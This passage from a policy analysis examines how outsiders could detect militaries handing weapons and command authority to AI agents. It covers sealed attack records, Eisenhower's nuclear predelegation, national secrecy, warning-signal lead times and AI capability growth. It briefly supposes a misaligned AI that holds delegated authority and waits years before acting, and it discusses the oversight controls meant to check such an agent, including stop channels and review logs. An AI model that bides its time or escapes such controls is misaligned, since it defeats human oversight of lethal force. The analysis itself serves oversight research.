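4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes on regular visits. The government keeps the records themselves.
5. Months later, the inspectors can ask for the record of that attack and compute its hash again.

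If the hashes match and the command came before the launch, a person very probably ordered the attack. If the government can't produce a matching record, the drone may have acted alone. Altmann suggests that inspectors pick some attacks to check at random and others because they look suspicious. For instance, drones might react faster than any person could, or a swarm might split into more independent groups than there could be operators.

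These clues can mislead. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that hundreds of drones may appear to coordinate when they are only following pre-programmed GPS routes. He suggests checking whether the drones change their behaviour when something unexpected happens, and examining wreckage. A drone with no way to receive commands was probably autonomous, a clue the Zaporizhzhia investigators later relied on. A drone with no specialised AI chip probably wasn't. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and an accusation can remain unresolved for years. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. Turkey's defence procurement chief denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology.

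A drone that explodes on impact can't keep a sealed record, so Altmann proposes that it transmit its data to the control station just before the attack. Jamming could block that transmission, so the scheme would be least reliable in jammed areas, where the pressure to delegate is greatest. Altmann accepts that self-destructing weapons and possible methods of cheating need more study.

The records could still show that operators were approving targets with little or no review, because investigators could see how long an operator looked at each target before agreeing. The records would not cover an agent that moves unarmed drones without ordering an attack. A version of this record-keeping system for orchestration software would have to seal a record of every task.

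States might not accept any of this. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed past attempts to ban or regulate weapons and concluded that success depends on how useful a weapon is compared with how horrible people find it, and on whether political conditions make control feasible. CNAS (2022), where Scharre works, adds that openness that reassures a rival may also reveal weaknesses. Sealed hashes reduce this problem because inspectors hold only meaningless strings until the fighting has moved on.

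Politics may be the larger obstacle. According to an analysis of earlier treaties (Uppsala University, 2026), verification needs mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability, and that time has passed. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Even agreed inspections may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of a suspected violator, but none has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

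Altmann replies that governments have sometimes complained about verification to avoid opposing arms control openly. He thinks the extra equipment would cost little and that the main problem is a lack of political will. Gubrud and Altmann add that states regularly respect some bans that have no verification, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But armies can fight well without those weapons. They want autonomy much more, so they would be more tempted to break a ban on it.

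Sealed records might at first be more useful within one country than between countries. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold hashes of the records before any treaty exists. In the United States, the intermediary could be an auditor who answers to Congress. Legislators could then check the Pentagon's assurances without revealing anything to a rival.

Outsiders can also watch the physical parts of delegation. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests regulating features that are visible from outside, such as a system's size, weight and payload. Of the five conditions for takeover relevance, the number of armed platforms is probably the easiest to monitor this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspections of military factories could be ready in two to four years, but predicts that political resistance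 and loss of privacy will be serious barriers.

Large trials are also hard to hide. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expect national intelligence agencies to notice any prohibited programme big enough to threaten a rival. Their argument is more convincing for a new weapon than for a change in an AI agent's authority, because an army could test an agent for years with officers approving every task, then remove the approvals without a new trial.

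### Eisenhower's advance authorisation

The United States has hidden a very large delegation of force before. In the 1950s President Eisenhower gave senior commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency without asking him. This was standing authority in the sense used here, although it was given to people rather than software, and both Kennedy and Johnson left it in place. Much of the record is now public, so we can check what an outsider could have noticed at the time.

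The delegation of nuclear authority began with air defence. In February 1955 a panel led by James Killian, the president of MIT, warned that there might be no time to get the US president's permission once radar detected Soviet bombers. It recommended "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". Eisenhower signed an authorisation for anti-aircraft weapons on April 18, 1956. *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, a policy paper from the period, also provided for authorisation "given in advance", but it was an internal document.

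On May 22, 1957, Eisenhower approved much broader guidelines for predelegating nuclear weapons use, which became instructions to top commanders in late 1959. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) describes their purpose as allowing a rapid response if, for example, an attack on Washington had killed the president. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, notes that the commander in Europe could also have answered an overwhelming conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

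The public learned of the air-defence authority quite early. Officials had announced the weapons, and in July 1957 five Air Force officers stood in the Nevada desert while a Genie exploded 18,000 feet above them. In September General Earle Partridge, who led the air-defence command, told U.S. News and World Report that the president had approved the use of any weapon against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". Hardly anyone reacted until thirteen months later, when the New York Times cited the interview and caused a stir.

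The Pentagon had cleared Partridge's interview, and his command had used it to brief other reporters. About a month before the Times story, the Pentagon withdrew permission to discuss the subject, but the wording was so vague that Partridge wasn't sure it applied to him. After the story, the Pentagon issued more precise rules against public comment. The best public evidence therefore came from a general who spoke freely before his superiors had decided what was secret.

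Eisenhower controlled the broader instructions much more tightly. In June 1958 he wanted only six or seven commanders to read them, and he wanted each to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces.

| Authority | Approved | First known public sign | Delay |
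| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear air defence | April 1956 | Magazine interview, September 1957 | 17 months |
| Wider emergency use | Instructions in late 1959, on guidelines from May 1957 | Historian's article, spring 1983 | About 23 years |

The government released the text of the wider instructions only in April 2001, and parts remain secret. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, a sentence on the limits of the delegated authority breaks off at a deletion.

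For an analyst in 1958, Partridge's interview was close to proof of the air-defence authority but only moderate evidence of any wider authority. The analyst could have reasoned that missiles would leave even less time than bombers, and that a president who had delegated once because time was short might do so again. That guess would have been right, since Eisenhower had approved the wider guidelines four months before the interview. But no public event showed whether he had extended the authority or refused to. Similarly, an official who talks candidly about automatic base defences today could work for a military that has secretly granted an AI much broader permissions.

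Handing military force to an AI would probably involve more people than Eisenhower's instructions did. Engineers would have to connect the software, and crews would notice that orders no longer came from an officer they knew. But a plan can stay secret even when a fairly large number of people know about it. In 1958 the Pentagon planned to fire nuclear anti-aircraft weapons over the Gulf of Mexico. Health departments in four states agreed to help collect samples, and American diplomats consulted Cuba and Mexico. Eisenhower stopped the test a week beforehand, federal officials asked the states to forget about it, and there is no evidence that the public learned of the plan at the time.

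Historians can study this delegation because officials eventually released the documents, so the comparison does not show how many other delegations remain hidden.

### Openness in five countries

The United States publishes far more about who may approve an autonomous weapon than the other countries considered here. Its auditors, courts and legislators add to the record, but its rules of engagement and network permissions are usually secret. Foreign researchers also use what it publishes. Within three weeks of NSPM-11, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai had published an analysis of it, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). American researchers have no comparable Chinese order to analyse.

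China is probably the hardest of the five to assess. It has no independent press or courts to force disclosure, and it has not been using its drones in a major war, where an enemy could study the wreckage. Outsiders depend mostly on what the Chinese government and foreign intelligence agencies choose to reveal.

Russia reveals more than it intends to because Ukraine collects its drones, but its own statements are unreliable. At a Russian forum in 2025, developers claimed swarm AI and full autonomy when they presented a ground robot that carries several small drones. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, judged that Russian systems still depended mainly on operators. Exhibitors have reason to exaggerate, so a claim of autonomy at a trade show should count as much weaker evidence than a recovered drone with no antenna.

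Ukraine is fairly open about Russian weapons but less open about its own. Its officials showed reporters the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia. Meduza reports that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said Ukraine is testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. His admission is good evidence because it doesn't help Ukraine criticise Russia, but it doesn't cover what the systems may attack or who sets their limits.

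Most of what outsiders know about Israel's practice comes from unnamed officers who spoke to journalists, and the army denies their accounts. Campaigners rely on the press for other wars too. In an August paper calling for treaty negotiations, Stop Killer Robots (2026) cites a +972 investigation on Gaza, a Bloomberg report on Iran and a New York Times article on Ukraine.

These differences make the most open state look the most dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States and China each issue ten orders that loosen the rules for approving attacks, and that outsiders discover half of the American orders and a tenth of the Chinese ones. On average, they would count five American orders and one Chinese order, even though the two countries had behaved identically. About a third of the time, they would find no Chinese orders. Analysts could correct for this if they knew the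 true rates of discovery, but nobody knows them.

Comparing each country with its own past is safer than comparing it with other countries. If the Pentagon stops promising that commanders control each engagement, that is informative no matter how little China publishes. Comparisons between countries should use the same kind of evidence for each, such as independent specialists' teardowns of Russian and Ukrainian drones. When a state hides nearly everything, the absence of visible signals should barely lower the estimate of risk.

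Assuming the worst about a secretive rival is also a mistake. NSPM-11 says that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" but cites no evidence. The claim may be true, but it gives American officials a reason to loosen their own controls, and an equally suspicious Chinese official could use the published American documents to justify doing the same.

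The bias can also discourage openness. Officials who publish a directive give critics something to quote, but they may face only a few questions about the delay if they withhold it. If legislators and campaigners objected to an unpublished directive as strongly as to a bad one, officials would have less to gain from secrecy.

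## How early the signals would appear

Lead time is the interval between the moment when outsiders could see a signal and the moment when the authority it points to is in use:

lead time = date the authority comes into use − date the signal becomes visible

A positive lead time leaves time to object, while a negative one means the system already had the authority when outsiders found out. Suppose the deputy secretary of defense waives the review of an attack drone on March 1, a fleet uses the drone on March 3, and the notice reaches Congress on March 31. The Pentagon has met its 30-day deadline, but the lead time is minus 28 days.

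Lead time here runs until an AI starts using the military authority delegated to it, not until an AI takes power. A misaligned system might wait years before acting, so a signal that appears after that point can still leave time to take the authority back. Taking it back becomes harder once commanders rely on the system and the people who used to do its work have moved on.

### Signals before, during and after delegation

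Budgets, tenders and policy drafts appear before AI systems use delegated authority, because a military usually has to pay for a system and build it first. They show what officials want, which may differ from what commanders later permit.

A change in the rules of engagement would appear at about the same time as the AI receives the authority, since an order can take effect within an hour of a commander signing it. Most waivers would probably appear then too, but their timing varies more because Directive 3000.09 requires approval before development and again before fielding. A waiver of the first approval might come a year or more before any use, and a waiver of the second only days before.

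Notices, audits and accident reports mostly appear after the events they cover. For example, the Government Accountability Office's October 2026 study gave February staffing figures for the Pentagon's responsible-AI office, so the figures were about eight months old when the public saw them.

### The usual order in peacetime

In peacetime, a military usually adopts a new system in a set order and changes the rules for its use last. An army that wants an agent to direct 60 drones would first settle what kind of system its policy allows. It would then ask the legislature for money, invite companies to compete, test the winning software in exercises and issue it to units. At first, officers would probably review every task the agent assigned. After a year of good results, a commander might let the agent assign tasks without review.

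Outsiders can often follow the first four steps, at least in outline. In the last step, a commander hands over authority to the AI, which requires no new purchase or trial. This could happen the day after the system is fielded, five years later or never. Budgets and tenders therefore help an analyst estimate the earliest date delegation could happen, but are a poor guide to when it will.

Policy changes tend to come before tenders, but not always, even outside wartime. The Pentagon opened its $100 million orchestrator contest in January 2026, more than a month before the war with Iran, but President Trump didn't order the update to Directive 3000.09 until June. An analyst who waited for the new policy before looking at tenders would have started five months late.

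### Three American programmes

| Programme | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Maven | Launch in 2017 | September 30, 2026, deadline to become a program of record | About 9 years |
| Maven Smart System | First contract, May 2024 | Start of the Iran campaign, February 28, 2026 | 21 months |
| Replicator | Announcement, August 2023 | Planned delivery of thousands of drones, August 2025 | 24 months |
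| Replicator | Announcement, August 2023 | Reported move to its successor, November 2025 | 27 months |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Announcement, September 30, 2026 | Planned initial capability, October 1, 2027 | 12 months |

Project Maven has progressed slowly and unevenly since it began in 2017 as an effort to have software find objects in surveillance video. *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported in October 2022 that Congress was holding up a reorganisation of the project. The following year, the project moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and became a program of record there, according to a Palantir press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a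 memo ordering that the Maven Smart System also become a program of record by the end of September. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced whether it met that deadline.

Maven took six or nine years to gain a settled place in the budget, depending on the milestone used. Neither figure is very useful for warning, because the software's spread did not depend on that status. The May 2024 contract, worth up to $480 million, initially covered five of the 11 combatant commands. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that all 11 were using Maven by March 21, 2026.

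A change in Maven's role would be more informative than its budget status. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing information and a platform for command and control are "two fundamentally different things", and that Maven could in theory become a command-and-control platform. Feinberg's memo ordered a plan that would consider putting Maven under a new office for connecting the military's sensors, weapons and decision-makers. If the Pentagon moved Maven there, outsiders might have months of warning before an administrator gave any model in Maven permission to send orders. But the office could run Maven for years without granting that permission.

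The Pentagon's Replicator programme shows how unreliable an official schedule can be. Its goal was to field "multiple thousands" of expendable autonomous systems within 24 months (Department of Defense, 2024). A former director of the programme's drone effort said his team had helped supply hundreds by the time he left in the summer of 2025, and suggested that thousands more were on contract (DefenseScoop, 2025). That November, the Pentagon confirmed that the whole portfolio had moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, but the exact number of drones fielded remained classified (The Washington Times, 2025).

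An analyst who trusted the Pentagon's schedule for its Replicator drone programme would have expected a large drone force too soon. The delay lengthened the lead time, though secrecy about the number of drones made it hard to tell by how much. The announcement also did not say which AI the military would trust in weapons, which matters most for delegation. Three months later, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the programme would probably force decisions on that question. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal assessment.

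Autonomous Warfare Command has a much tighter timetable. CSIS notes that on April 29, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised legislators an autonomous-warfare command under an existing command. On September 30 he announced a larger one with its own four-star commander. The November 30 planning memo gave officials until December 4 to send guidance to the force and tell the services to set up robotics careers, until December 31 to confer with Congress about the command's powers, and until January 7, 2027, to nominate a commander.

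Anyone who noticed Hegseth's remark in April had 17 months' notice of the command's planned initial capability, while those who waited for the announcement had 12. That warning time could shrink. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs legislation. A bill would give legislators an occasion to ask who will approve attacks, but if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth could use his existing powers, and the Pentagon could start much of the work without that debate.

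An AI could receive authority before or after October 1, 2027. The command could open with officers approving every attack, or another command could loosen its rules before that date.

### How war changes the order

War can shorten the steps or lead a military to use a system before completing them. The campaign against Iran began on February 28, 2026, nine days before Feinberg signed the Maven memo. US forces were already using Maven widely in the campaign, according to Bloomberg (2026). The deadline for giving Maven formal status was seven months after the first strikes.

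Formal status matters because other rules tend to follow it. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that work on doctrine, training and the like doesn't really start until the services see that something is a program of record. She also thought Maven had grown so fast partly because it had so little structure. If she is right, the lack of formal rules helped the software reach so many commands before those rules existed.

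The Pentagon's revised joint targeting doctrine also came late. It was approved in April, at least a month after the campaign began. Staff had probably been drafting it for much longer, so the war may not have caused the change. But an analyst who waited for it would have missed the first weeks of the largest known use of AI in American targeting.

Maven was still subject to rules. Directive 3000.09 was in force, Palantir had a contract, and officials maintain that commanders made the decisions. The case is good evidence that a military can use an AI system in war before settling its formal status and doctrine, but it does not establish that anyone gave an AI standing authority to attack.

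Ukraine's Delta, which volunteers began in 2016, skipped the early steps. According to CSIS, it was connected to NATO standards only once it was working. Russia spent about twenty years on an ambitious plan for linking its forces, but has effectively shelved it in favour of tools developed at the front. A foreign analyst who followed only the official plan would have missed those tools.

Wartime secrecy cuts lead time further because outsiders see the signals later. For *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands whether the change in Maven's status might disrupt their operations. Most declined to answer or referred the question to the Pentagon, which cited operational security. That may have been a reasonable precaution, but officials would give the same reply if they had something to hide.

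During a war, analysts should give more attention to soldiers' accounts, captured weapons and unexplained changes in the pace of attacks than to budgets. Even these signals may come late. If the officers who spoke to +972 about Lavender are right, the military had been relying on the system for about five months before their accounts were published.

### How far AI advances in the meantime

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. This horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are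 improving rapidly*, found in November. At that rate:

growth over t months = 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

The horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year, so it grows roughly tenfold between one yearly report to Congress and the next. It grows by about a fifth over the 30 days that the Pentagon has to send notice of a waiver. By this measure, the notice is nearly current when it arrives, but the oldest entries in a yearly report may describe models that the military has since replaced several times.

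These figures are fairly robust for short periods. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. That would put yearly growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

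Projections over longer periods depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. If the current rate held for 27 months, the duration of Replicator, the time horizon would grow about 180-fold. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave an earlier doubling time of seven months, at which it would grow only about 14-fold. A planner who starts a drone programme today therefore has little idea how capable the models will be when the drones arrive.

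The time-horizon tasks involve programming and AI research, so a tenfold longer horizon does not make a model ten times as fit for combat. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

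AI progress in programming may also not carry over to fighting. A programmer can run a test to see whether code works, and developers can train models on thousands of such tests. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's own update found models weaker at judgement. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A commander has to judge unclear situations while an enemy tries to deceive them, and a model that succeeds at that only half the time could be disastrous.

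The comparison doesn't show that models are unfit for combat either. Much of an orchestration agent's work is planning and using software, and models may improve at some of that as quickly as they have at programming. Commanders may also hand over authority because AI seems to be advancing quickly, even if nobody has tested it in battle. The Star reports that company chiefs have already radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments.

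The pace of AI progress matters most for permissions that stay in force while the model behind them changes. Suppose a brigade lets an agent move unarmed drones without review, and a year later its supplier installs a much better planner. The agent could now do far more with the same authority, even though no one had changed an order, bought a new system or issued a waiver. A legislature could close this gap by requiring notice whenever a new model starts operating under an existing permission, instead of relying on a yearly report.

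### Early signals and strong signals

The cases suggest a rough order in which the four signals would appear. The lead times below are estimates for a military about as open as the United States'.

| Signal | What outsiders would probably see first | Likely lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents that assign tasks to many platforms | A tender or trial | One to two years in peacetime |
| Waivers of weapons review | A notice to Congress | A year or more if the waiver comes before development; from a few weeks to minus 30 days if it comes just before fielding |
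| AI write access to command networks | A leaked or disclosed contract | A few months at best, and often negative |
| Rules of engagement that drop approval of each attack | A leak or an officer's account | Usually negative, by months or years |

Orchestration agents would give the earliest warning because they take time to build and the Pentagon needs companies to build them. Ten months after the orchestrator contest opened, the software was still in development. Waivers come second, though mainly for legislators, since the public may never see the notice. Write access comes next because an administrator can grant it in minutes once a model is on the network. Changes to the rules of engagement come last because a commander can make them without buying anything and the order is usually secret. When Eisenhower authorised nuclear air defence in advance, the first known public sign came 17 months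 later.

Early signals are the least useful for telling dangerous militaries from harmless ones, because even a military that wants to keep people in charge of every attack buys drones, pays for software to coordinate them and holds contests. In the invented example of 2,000 militaries, about nine in ten of those that showed the weak signal were harmless. If legislators investigated every military that showed it, people might stop paying attention before an investigation found anything.

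That is a good argument against treating a tender as proof, but a weaker one against asking questions about it. Suppose a committee follows up a weak signal, with a likelihood ratio of 2, by asking whether the software will be able to send tasks that nobody has reviewed. The answer is evasive, which is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If the signal and the answer are independent evidence, their combined ratio is 10, and the estimate rises from 5 percent to 34 percent. A leaked order with a ratio of 10 would produce the same estimate, but perhaps a year or two later, when the agent would already be in command of the drones.

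An early question can also make later evidence easier to obtain. While a contract is still open, legislators can require the supplier to log which tasks a person reviewed and to build a stop channel that the agent doesn't control. Adding either after thirty brigades depend on the software would take longer and meet more resistance. This works only if the committee has the power to demand an answer and the military buys the software through an open process before using it, which a country at war might not do.
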